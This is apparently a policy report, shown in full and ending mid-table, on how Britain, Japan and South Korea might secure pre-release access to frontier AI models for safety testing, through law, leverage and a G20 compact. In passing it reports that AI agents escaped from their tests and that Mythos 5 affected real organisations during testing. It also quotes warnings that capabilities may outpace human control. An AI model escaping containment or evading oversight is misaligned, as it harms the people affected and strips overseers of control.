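Taira said that the safety institute and the cybersecurity office would support Japan's financial regulator. The government's package of measures against AI-enabled hacking, Project YATA-Shield, also lists technical support from the institute, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*. The institute may well have had access to Mythos, since it could hardly give detailed advice about the model without using it. But it could also have advised banks on how to install security patches quickly, which would not require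 access.

Even if the institute did have Mythos, its access would not have matched AISI's. Safety testers need to learn about the model itself, early enough for the developer to respond, and a bank does not do this when it uses Mythos to search its own software. Japan's access began in June, but other organisations had been using Mythos since April.

The export controls followed ten days later. They covered the newer Mythos 5, so Japanese organisations that had received only the preview may have kept it, as some American companies did.

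South Korea's agreement with Anthropic has a similar defensive purpose and covers cooperation on finding software vulnerabilities, including in the financial sector. DigitalToday's account of the agreement does not mention Mythos.

### Japanese and Korean law

Japan's AI law of 2025 relies mainly on cooperation. According to an outline published by the Foreign Press Center Japan (2025), the state collects information, investigates cases in which AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and gives businesses guidance and advice. Businesses have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures.

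The government could argue that this duty covers a request to test a model. But the duty is very general, and the outline mentions no fine for a developer that declines. A Japanese minister who asked OpenAI for an unreleased model would therefore seem to have less to threaten it with than the European Commission.

Article 16, on research and studies, may be more useful. The government plans to collect information about the safety measures of large technology companies, and could learn from it which other governments a developer has allowed to test its models. In its July plan, Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) promised to use Article 16 in a "more agile manner" and to keep reviewing the AI law as more capable models appear. Those reviews could lead to a stronger power later, though the plan does not propose one.

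South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and places safety duties on the developers of the largest models. Money Today reports that more than six months later, the country still had no legal or institutional channel for receiving and inspecting models before release. The ministry may be able to obtain information about a model already on sale in South Korea, but that would not help the institute test unreleased models.

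The second premise, that foreign institutes have no enforceable right to early access, therefore holds for South Korea and almost certainly for Japan.

### Why Britain gets more

Britain, Japan and South Korea are all close American allies, and Japan at least has made good use of this. Its Cabinet Office signed the *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) with the US government the day before its institute signed with Anthropic, and Bessent brought the news about Mythos. The Asian governments also have some bargaining power because of the region's role in supplying chips. But neither advantage is known to have brought an Asian institute early access. Closeness to Washington explains quite well why Japanese banks got Mythos, but not why Britain's AISI got it two months earlier.

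Security arrangements might matter more, since a developer will not give a careless tester a model without safeguards. Japan's institute has formal ties to security agencies through its council of 12 ministries and agencies, which includes the National Security Secretariat, the cybersecurity office, the police and the defence ministry. But council membership does not place intelligence officers on the testing team, whereas some of AISI's staff come from such agencies. South Korea's institute is part of a state research institute, so it may look more like a university laboratory than a security partner.

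The largest known difference is in staff and purpose. Japan's institute had roughly 30 people in December 2025, and a draft government plan called for doubling that number "immediately", according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. AISI has more than a hundred technical experts. The Japanese institute has also spent much of its time on other work, including guides for businesses on data quality, responding to AI incidents and appointing a chief AI officer. Its director, Murakami, describes its purpose in *JAI-Trust* (2026) as making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

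A Japanese company may well get more from a guide to data quality than from a report on a simulated network attack, but such guides give OpenAI little reason to send Japan's institute a model three weeks before launch. The best explanation for Britain's better access seems to be the record of Britain's AISI in finding weaknesses that developers then fixed, though early access also helps an institute build such a record. An institute without early access has to build its record on models that thousands of other people are already testing.

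Developers may also think that one foreign tester is enough. Each additional institute takes staff time and adds some risk of a leak, and if AISI and CAISI have both examined a model, a third government may find little new. In that case, Japan's institute might still have to wait for access even if it improved greatly.

Japan may soon provide a test of these explanations. In its July plan, it promises to "fundamentally strengthen" its institute, recruit more technical staff and evaluate highly capable models "proactively" for threats to national security. If the main obstacle is a lack of capacity, American developers will probably begin to offer the institute new models as it grows.

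By then Washington may have more say over access. In September the White House tried to make even AISI wait, and Britain's AI minister could not confirm until 12 October that the institute would keep its early access, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*. Officials in Asia had seen the danger by July. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, said the American restrictions on Mythos had unsettled institutes in several countries. Delegates at a meeting in Seoul asked the US government to share relevant information with them before it took similar action again, though a warning would not have let them keep the models.

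## Whether Britain could require access by law

AISI gets far more access from American developers than the institutes in Japan and South Korea do, but it has no more legal right to it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could give it such a right. As early as May 2024, Greg Clark, then chair of the Commons science committee, wanted the next government to "stand ready to legislate quickly" if regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed, according to Computer Weekly. Pressure for a law grew in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents escaped from their tests and Anthropic left AISI out of the Mythos 5.1 launch.

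Parliament can make rules for foreign companies, so passing a law would be easier than ensuring that it got a model to AISI a few weeks before launch. That would depend on how the law was drafted and on the US government.

### What the law would need

A drafter would first have to decide which models the law covers. The EU relies mainly on the amount of computing used in training. That measure is easy to apply before anyone has tested the model, but it goes out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. A definition based on dangerous abilities would last longer, but someone would have to test a model to establish whether its developer had to give AISI access for testing. The law should also cover new versions of existing models, since a developer can change a model's safeguards without training a new one.

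The duty to provide access would have to begin before release. The law should set the starting date by counting back from the first use by anyone outside the developer, so that it also covers restricted releases. A stricter law could count from the first use by the developer's own staff.

Britain also needs a link to the developer that justifies applying British law to it.

| Link to Britain | Developers it would catch | Main weakness |
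|---|---|---|
| Training the model in Britain | Probably few | Developers can train elsewhere |
| Staff or offices in Britain | Google DeepMind and any others with British offices | Developers can move them |
| Use by a British essential service | Suppliers to power companies, data centres and so on | Usually begins after release |
| Sales to British customers | Every developer that wants British revenue | Developers can stay away |

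A British copyright case illustrates the weakness of the first link. The picture agency Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI for copying its images in training. By the trial, Getty had accepted that there was no evidence of any training in Britain and dropped that claim (Breese 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

Sales are the most promising link, but an unreleased model has no customers yet, a problem that also limits the EU's power. Parliament could get round this by making early access a condition of sale. A developer could then supply a frontier model to British customers only if AISI had received it, say, 30 days earlier. Many countries regulate new medicines in roughly this way.

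The penalty for refusing access could be a fine or a ban on sales. A fine works only against a company with British revenue or property to lose, and a ban also harms the company's British customers.

Finally, AISI would hold dangerous versions of models that developers had not chosen to give it, so the law would need rules on storage, staff vetting and testing. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) has drawn up an "Access–Risk Matrix" for outside testing, which would be a sensible place to start. Developers could fairly insist on such rules because Mythos 5 affected real organisations during AISI's tests in the summer of 2026.

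### The AI clause in the cyber bill

The nearest thing to such a law is a clause that the government added to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October 2026. Ministers introduced the Bill in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025 (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2025) for a different purpose, to amend 2018 regulations that make certain organisations secure their computer systems and report incidents. The regulations cover operators of essential services, such as energy, transport, water and health, and some digital businesses, including search engines and cloud providers (Travers Smith, *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*).

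The government at first resisted widening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In a Commons debate in January 2026, a minister said "the scope of the Bill is tight" because it concentrates on services whose failure would threaten lives (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*). In May, another member asked whether the government would change the Bill in response to the new dangers. The minister praised AISI's work with developers before deployment and promised only to keep the matter "under review", according to Westminster Brief.

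Members of the House of Lords then tried to bring AI under the Bill. An August list of amendments from UK Parliament includes one by Baroness Kidron to find out whether the Bill covered large language models and chatbots. Another of hers would have let AISI or the data protection regulator bring an otherwise exempt provider under the Bill if it posed a risk to public safety. MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026) reports another proposal that month, to make regulated AI services prove that they could neither carry out nor support cyber-attacks. Judging by AISI's test results, the best American models would have trouble proving that.

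The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October. The official account, as summarised in Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, gives the clause the modest aim of helping the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from happening again. Secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an act) and a consultation with industry would follow.

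In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an article for the website UnHerd, Smith (2026) describes much broader powers. By her account, the government could regulate AI companies "located anywhere in the world", inspect them, test their platforms, require them to test their own models, and impose sanctions if they refuse.

Both accounts could be accurate, since the official one gives the clause's purpose and Smith describes its powers. But her claim about its reach needs a qualification, because the Bill would apply to a developer abroad only if the developer's model had a British user. She explains that a developer could come within the Bill as a "critical supplier" if a British energy company or data centre used its model. The EU's AI Act applies to American companies through their European customers in much the same way.

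Smith says the route through users also applies to open-weight models. Moonshot, in Beijing, could therefore become a critical supplier because a British data centre had installed its Kimi model, even if it had sold nothing to anyone in Britain. The government would probably struggle to enforce an inspection in Beijing.

For early access, the timing of a legal power matters more than its reach. The stated aim is to learn from incidents, which suggests testing after something has gone wrong. The supplier route also requires that a British organisation already use the model. But a power to make a supplier test its models could extend to the next model if the rules apply to the whole company. Suppose a British power company uses GPT-6 Astra. The government could examine only that model if the rules cover just the product supplied, but it might be able to demand tests of the model's successor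 before launch if they cover OpenAI as a supplier.

Secondary legislation will have to settle this. Until then, the clause gives AISI no clear right to test a model before release, and it seems to deal mostly with what happens afterwards. The clause is also part of a cyber security bill, so it would be a strange basis for testing whether a model can help someone make anthrax.

| What a right to early access needs | What the clause seems to provide |
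|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that British essential services use, at least |
| Duty before release | Unclear, and the stated aim is learning from incidents |
| Link to Britain | A British user |
| Penalty | Sanctions for companies that refuse |
| Secure handling | Limits on sharing information abroad |

The limits in the last row come from a separate commitment the government announced at the same time. It would restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If that restriction covers findings about AI models, AISI could share them with CAISI but not with the institutes in Japan, South Korea or Singapore.

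By 24 October the Bill had reached its final substantive stage for amendments. Smith complained that the following Monday would probably be the only real chance for either House to examine the clause. Even once the Bill is law, the clause will do little until ministers have consulted industry and written the rules.

### What Parliament's committees want

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, began an inquiry into AI safety in October. It heard first from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then AISI. The committee promised to judge the Bill's new protections against this evidence (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

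The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) came out on 18 November, a month after the government tabled the clause. It finds ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, and the second is a "lack of statutory powers for model access". That supports the narrow reading of the clause, although the committee might have written the same about a broad power that was not yet in force.

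The report explains the gap by noting that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor action if the government thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees. The committee therefore treats access as one of several missing powers. It also wants controls on the use of models inside companies, safety evidence before release and a "power to stop" deployment. Without that last power, a launch could go ahead even if AISI found a serious danger in time.

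The committee recommends measures for every gap, but concedes that most of the best models come from American and Chinese companies "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". This overstates the legal limit, because a company that sells in Britain has to follow British rules on what it sells, though those rules may be hard to enforce against foreign companies. Perhaps for this reason, the committee also wants an international convention on AI safety, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to get one.

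The Joint Committee on Human Rights also called for a new AI law, along with an oversight body with enforcement powers, according to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026). In September the committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) examined, among other things, whether regulators test AI systems before they reach the market. The same month, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)).

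The government has two months to answer a committee's report (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*), so its reply on model access may not come until mid-January 2027. Ministers have not sounded keen to legislate. Narayan, the AI minister, said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", though he was talking about a ban on superintelligence. The government said in earlier evidence to a parliamentary committee (UK Parliament) that it had built up expertise first, mainly through AISI, and that "static forms of regulation" might not suit future developments.

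### The case for a legal duty

The simplest argument for a legal requirement is that voluntary access failed in September, though AISI had done nothing to lose Anthropic's goodwill except perhaps publish an account of an embarrassing accident. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in the Commons about the model AISI had not been given. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", but he had no power to make Anthropic hand the model over.

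A duty would also treat developers equally. At the moment, a company that gives AISI three weeks with a new model is at a disadvantage, because a competitor that gives it no access can launch sooner. If both had the same duty, neither would gain by refusing. The duty would also cover companies such as xAI and Meta, whose cooperation the government will not confirm.

AISI's directors have since given ministers another reason to want independent tests. On 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that developers increasingly use AI to build their next models. The directors remain highly uncertain, but they think AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).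 They also found "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

The quoted passages discuss control of AI and include no call for a legal right to models, but they are relevant to the argument about access. If the control techniques are unreliable, a developer's assurance that its model is safe is less trustworthy, which makes an outside check more valuable. If models are helping to build their successors, some of the danger arises inside the company months before launch, so a duty that began 30 days before sale would start too late to cover it.

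Burnham listed "independent verification" of AI development among his principles for a G20 agreement. Nobody can verify a model independently without access to it, so he may be asking other countries to accept a principle that Britain has not put into its own law.

### The case against

Opponents of a legal duty worry most that it would damage trust. Developers have given AISI much more help than any statute would be likely to list. A company forced to give access might send the required model on time and leave its lawyers to answer the testers' questions. Even a law that demanded "reasonable assistance" couldn't make engineers volunteer information that the testers hadn't thought to ask for.

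This objection has merit, but it assumes that compulsion would replace cooperation. Developers would still have a reason to help AISI, because they would benefit when it found their mistakes. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee evidently thinks Britain can have both, since it also wants the government to protect and strengthen voluntary cooperation. A legal power would do the least damage if ministers used it only after a developer had refused access.

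A related worry is that AISI would turn from a research partner into a regulator. A company that might share a list of known weaknesses with a research partner would be reckless to give it to a body that could fine it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI is well placed to act as an "honest broker" on technical questions because it belongs to neither AI superpower, and that role would suffer if it also punished companies.

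Parliament could give the power to a different body, such as the one the human rights committee wants, and leave AISI to do the testing. This would not entirely reassure developers, because AISI would presumably have to tell the regulator about anything alarming. The law could limit how the regulator uses what AISI learns, for instance by ruling out fines for weaknesses that a developer disclosed itself.

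Developers might also withhold models from Britain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulation, but Britain has no general law on frontier AI, so something else must cause at least part of its 7%. If European rules caused the whole difference between Britain and the EU, copying them would lead developers to delay or withhold about four more releases in every hundred in Britain.

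A condition of sale could do more harm than that, because the wait would apply to every frontier model. If American agencies took their 30 days first and AISI then took another 30, a developer could launch in the United States a month before it launched in Britain. If the model could find software flaws, British defenders would spend that month without a tool that attackers elsewhere might already be using. Testing at the same time would avoid the delay, but a British law can't make the American agencies agree to that.

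A British law could also provoke American retaliation. Washington has already threatened the EU with tariffs and suspended its technology deal with Britain. Britain would face such threats alone, with a smaller market than the EU's. Its best defence would be to ask for very little. The US government also asks developers for models before release, so it would find it awkward to call the same request from Britain unreasonable. An administration that wants to test models first might still object, unless the British law expressly allowed for that.

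On balance, a limited power to require access seems worth having, if it is held in reserve and by a body other than AISI. A general duty to provide access to every frontier model would risk more of the cooperation that makes AISI's testing useful.

### When American law forbids what British law requires

A British law could not guarantee access if the US government prohibited sharing. Suppose Britain made early access a condition of sale, and the US government then forbade OpenAI to give its next model to a foreign institute. OpenAI could obey both governments by not selling the model in Britain, which would leave both AISI and British customers without it. OpenAI could ask the Commerce Department for a licence to share the model, and the prospect of losing a market would give it a decent argument. If the department refused, British ministers would have to choose between waiving the condition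 and doing without the model.

If the British law required OpenAI to hand over the model with no exceptions, the company would face the same conflict as under the EU's AI Act. It would almost certainly obey the American order and risk a British fine, and AISI would still have no model. Parliament could excuse developers whose own government forbids them to comply, which would be fairer, but the US government could then remove the British duty at any time by forbidding compliance.

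The Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 lets British ministers forbid people who do business in Britain to comply with certain foreign trade measures. In 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, ministers used the Act to order several companies to carry on. The United States lifted the controls that November after negotiations with its allies. But that dispute involved turbines in a factory in Scotland, whereas a closed American model sits on the developer's servers, and British ministers cannot order the developer to run AISI's prompts on them.

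| What Washington does | Without a British law | With a British law |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Access depends on goodwill | AISI has a right to access, even from reluctant developers |
| Asks a developer to withhold a model | The developer probably complies | The developer has a legal reason to refuse |
| Orders a developer to withhold a model | No access | No access, and a fine or no British sales |

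A British law would therefore help most in the middle case, which is what happened in September. With such a law in place, Anthropic or OpenAI could have told the White House that complying with its request would mean losing British customers. The White House could have responded with an export control against AISI alone, but that would have had a weak legal basis and would have been a formal, signed act against an ally. An administration willing to make a quiet request might well not have gone that far.

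### Google DeepMind's London base

Google DeepMind is the only leading developer with its head office in Britain, so a British court could order its managers to appear, and inspectors could visit its building. If a copy of an unreleased Gemini model were on a computer in London, the case would be more like that of the turbines.

But Google can decide where to keep copies of the model weights. It could keep them on American servers and let its London researchers use them remotely, so inspectors would not find the weights in its London offices. Even a copy in London might fall under US export rules. It is hard to say whether a model that British researchers helped to build counts as American technology, and Google would be unlikely to risk prosecution by assuming that it doesn't.

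Google DeepMind's London base would matter more to Washington. Anthropic's foreign staff needed an exemption from the June order. A similar order against Google could bar some of DeepMind's London researchers from a model they had built, and Washington would find it difficult to exempt them while insisting that AISI, in the same city, was too great a risk. Washington would therefore have good reason to avoid such an order or make it very narrow.

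Britain would have a better chance of enforcing a law against Google DeepMind than against any other leading developer, although a determined American government could still prevent access. Even if Britain succeeded, AISI would gain access only to the Gemini models, whereas the export controls in June and the White House request in September concerned models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

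## What host countries can offer, withhold or do without

The British government wants an international agreement on AI safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so AISI will not soon have a legal right to new models. In the meantime, its access depends on leverage, meaning Britain's ability to make refusing access worse for a developer or the US government than granting it. Ministers have wanted more leverage for some time. *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026), a release from the science ministry, DSIT, reports an April speech on the subject by Liz Kendall, then technology secretary.

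Giving AISI early access is a small burden for a developer, so a host country may need only modest leverage to persuade one. The US government is harder to persuade, because it is barely affected when a developer loses a foreign customer or a good tester.

| Leverage | Who pays if the host uses it | Is the threat believable? | Whom it could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's expertise | Developers and AISI | Better as an offer | Developers, and US agencies a little |
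| Naming developers that refuse | The developer | Yes | Developers |
| Public contracts | The developer and public services | For new contracts | Developers |
| Barring a supplier | British customers and the developer | Hardly | Developers |
| Sites and energy | The developer, or the host once the site is running | Before construction | Mainly developers |
| Chips and equipment | Everyone, including the supplying country | No | Both, in theory |
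| Intelligence | Both governments | No | Washington |
| Joint action | All the members | Only if they stay united | Both |

### Expertise and publicity

AISI can't sensibly threaten to stop testing a developer's models, since a developer that refuses access has already decided to do without the tests. It can only make its testing more attractive. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but they see growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits, which makes AISI easier for developers to drop.

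American agencies benefit from AISI too. AISI has much more money than CAISI, and the two published joint findings on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the weights. CAISI's staff so have a reason to speak up for AISI. But the September request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which doesn't run the tests that AISI helps with.

AISI also makes Inspect, a free evaluation framework that several other national institutes and some American evaluators use. This earns Britain goodwill, but Britain could not withdraw the tool, because anyone can keep using an open-source copy.

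The British government could put pressure on developers by announcing which ones had refused to let AISI test a new model. A parliamentary committee asked it to do so in 2024, but it chooses not to. The threat would be believable because Britain would lose little by carrying it out, apart from the trust of companies that value discretion. It would work less well if the White House had asked the developer to refuse, since the developer could blame the White House. Even then, some of the embarrassment would fall on the people who made the request.

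### Customers and public contracts

American developers need foreign customers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that more and more of their revenue comes from outside the United States, which makes withdrawing a model from foreigners commercially unattractive. The companies are also financially fragile, because they raise and borrow far more than they earn. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May 2026, and its investors presumably expect worldwide sales.

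Foreign customers therefore have considerable weight together, but the prospect of lost sales did not prevent the June export controls.

One government's contracts matter much less. A £100 million contract with Anthropic would be worth about 0.2% of that funding round. It might still give Britain some leverage, since having one government as a customer helps a company sell to others, and Britain could make early access a condition of bidding for new work. If Anthropic refused, ministers could buy from OpenAI. But if Washington had asked every American developer to withhold new models, Britain would have no American competitor to switch to.

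Ministers have also told the companies how much they want their products. The *Deputy Prime Minister speech at the OpenAI Frontiers Conference* called for "an AI ecosystem to take root throughout the state". A government that says this at a company's own event is poorly placed to threaten to stop buying from it.

### How often developers delay releases in Europe

In late June 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of how often developers keep models from European customers. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI compared each model's availability in the United States, the EU and Britain, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay.

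Developers delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, or roughly 41 and 26 models. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases in their data mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language.

The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data. Britain's data protection law is much like the EU's, which helps explain why Britain lost 7% of releases despite having no general AI law. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed anything. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, notes their caution that the Act's rules on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period and that the Commission could not yet enforce them.

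The rates vary widely by company. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in Britain, so the other three companies' combined rates must be lower than the four-company averages. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's index at the time. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while that model ranked highest, but European programmers could use it through the API as soon as Americans could.

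The study is limited evidence about leverage. Companies don't always explain a delay, so the causes are partly guesswork. A percentage of releases also gives a minor model the same weight as a flagship. Most importantly, the study covers releases to customers. It cannot show how a developer would react if Britain demanded early access for AISI, because Britain never made that demand.

Still, the results suggest that developers will go without European customers for a while when the law worries them, though they seldom do so with their best models. In the first five months of 2026, they did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in Europe. They may now want European revenue more than they used to, or regulators may have made the rules clearer. If they do want the revenue more, a threat to close the market would influence them more than it would have a few years ago.

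Britain would find that threat harder to use than the EU would. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that companies may leave a market of Britain's size rather than meet requirements they don't already follow elsewhere. GovAI researcher John Lidiard advises policymakers to consider rollout delays when they design AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). But GovAI also thinks that American security concerns may now keep more frontier AI from Europeans than European regulation does, and repealing British rules would not protect Britain from an American export control.

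### The proposed power to bar a supplier

In August 2026 the British government proposed a much blunter power in amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Ministers could order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a particular supplier on national security grounds, or to disable or remove what they had already installed. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) lists energy, water, transport, health and data centres among those sectors.

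A minister could in theory threaten to use this power against a developer that refused AISI early access, arguing that no hospital or power company should rely on a model that British testers have not examined. This is reasonable for a model with serious hacking ability, but the government described the power as aimed particularly at suppliers with ties to hostile states, which hardly describes an American developer.

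British companies would also suffer much of the harm. A water company would lose a tool for finding flaws in its software, while attackers could keep using the same model or a similar one.

The power is based on the one Britain used to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks. Britain did that with strong American encouragement, and its phone companies could buy from Nokia or Ericsson instead. The main alternatives to American frontier models are Chinese, which is awkward for a power meant for use against hostile states.

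Ministers could use the power in secret. They would normally have to announce that they had given a company an order, but would not have to name the supplier or send it a copy. This would let them press a developer without a public quarrel with Washington, but it would also weaken the threat, because other developers would not learn that Britain had carried it out.

### Sites, energy and chips

AI developers need sites for their data centres. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3–5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion. Americans increasingly dislike having data centres nearby, and in one survey opposition rose by 12 points in four months. Foreign sites with spare electricity should therefore become more valuable.

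A host country could ask for early access to models before it approves a data centre's site or connects it to the grid. A threat to refuse is believable at that stage, since the host would lose only a project that doesn't exist yet. Once the data centre is running, cutting off its power would harm local customers and frighten other investors. Members of the House of Lords have proposed letting ministers shut down data centres in an emergency (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*), but a minister is unlikely to close one just because AISI didn't get to test a model.

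Britain has little to offer as a host, because industrial electricity in Europe costs about twice as much as in the United States. The United Arab Emirates has far more energy and money. It has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and agreed a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt campus, but it still had to accept American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Britain is therefore unlikely to change American terms by offering a site.

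The chip supply chain looks like host countries' strongest leverage. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on them. South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies important chemicals and equipment. American developers could not keep expanding if any of these countries stopped selling.

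The supplying country would suffer at once, however, because its companies would lose their best customers. Taiwan also depends on the United States for weapons, and ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the US government some control over who can buy them. A threat to cut off supplies in order to get a few weeks of model testing would therefore not be credible.

Even a limited restriction can backfire. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports of three chip-making chemicals to South Korea during a dispute over wartime labour. South Korean companies looked for other suppliers and developed some of the chemicals themselves, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023.

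These countries could more plausibly ask for early access as a small item in a large trade or technology deal. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend using strengths such as TSMC and ASML in negotiations over access to models. Japan already has a technology agreement with the United States, and Washington would give up much less by promising not to obstruct Japan's safety institute than by cutting tariffs. Britain would find this harder because it makes few advanced chips.

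### Intelligence ties

Britain and the United States share intelligence more closely than almost any other two countries. Britain could threaten to withhold some, but the United States collects much more, so Britain would probably lose more from a quarrel. Withholding intelligence would also put people in danger over a dispute about when models are tested.

British intelligence is more useful as something to offer. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. If AISI tested a model at the same time as the American agencies, those agencies would get a second set of findings about software flaws. This offer addresses the security worry behind the September request, although it won't persuade an official who thinks American companies should serve America first.

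Japan and South Korea are close American allies but do not belong to the Five Eyes, so they would find it harder to make the same offer.

### How much the hosts need American models

Most of these threats would deprive the host country of something it wants. Smith gives the example of a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts think about 70% of websites use. Someone used OpenAI's tools to find it in October. A country that shut out OpenAI would have to hope that someone elsewhere found such flaws and warned it.

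Almost no country can build an independent alternative to American frontier models. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, according to a think-tank index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. About 70% of the national AI projects in that index involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. On current trends, a training run for a large frontier model will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

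Britain has committed £2 billion, a large sum by its own standards, to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030. A consortium of British companies is also training a national open-weight model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that draws about five megawatts. A frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power.

Europe has built its own system before to avoid depending on the United States. It funded the Galileo navigation satellites, although it could use American GPS for free, because Washington could deny the service in a crisis. But a frontier model goes out of date within months, far sooner than a navigation satellite. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic, because it cannot buy continued access to American models on its own.

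### Joint action and the 2027 G20

Britain has the best testers outside the United States, the EU has a large market and the power to fine developers, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have chips or the means to make them. Before Andy Burnham became prime minister, Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) advised Britain to build the national strengths and alliances that give a middle power leverage.

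AISI and the European AI Office could sensibly start by working more closely together. *Looking ahead* (2025) recommends that they coordinate parts of their evaluations, for instance by agreeing on metrics and meeting regularly to interpret results, but work separately where confidentiality requires it. The AI Office could go further and appoint AISI's staff as outside experts when it uses its power to examine a model. That would combine AISI's expertise with the AI Office's legal powers, though developers might become as wary of AISI as they would be of a regulator.

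Coalition members would also have to resist separate deals. In June, while Macron was discussing "trusted partners" for several countries, Britain asked the White House to exempt British users. Washington can restore access to one ally at a time, so each government has a reason to settle early without the others.

Britain's most ambitious plan is to use its presidency of the G20, a forum of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. At the United Nations in September, Prime Minister Burnham promised standards that should secure the transparency and access "we need", according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026, translated from Danish). On 30 November he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human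 Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that his proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact, would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

The compact could help AISI, but unless the text gives each country's institute a role, a developer could meet its terms on independent checks by using only American evaluators.

The United States belongs to the G20, which works by consensus, so it can block or dilute whatever Britain proposes. Hours before Burnham's speech, Trump told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, lists as further obstacles China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a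 very tight timetable. Its headline refers to a "coalition of the willing". A coalition without the United States could agree much faster, but it would leave out the government most able to cut off access.

Burnham's role also limits the pressure he can apply. According to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026), he is presenting Britain as an "honest broker", a role it would soon lose if he threatened one of the parties. By pursuing the agreement before a domestic law, he also gives developers less reason to fear legislation in 2027. They might still support a mild agreement to try to avoid a stricter law later.

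### What an institute could do without early access

If all this leverage failed, an institute would have to learn about new models in other ways. The argument's fifth premise is that no other way provides the same knowledge as early access.

| Fallback | What an institute could still learn | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
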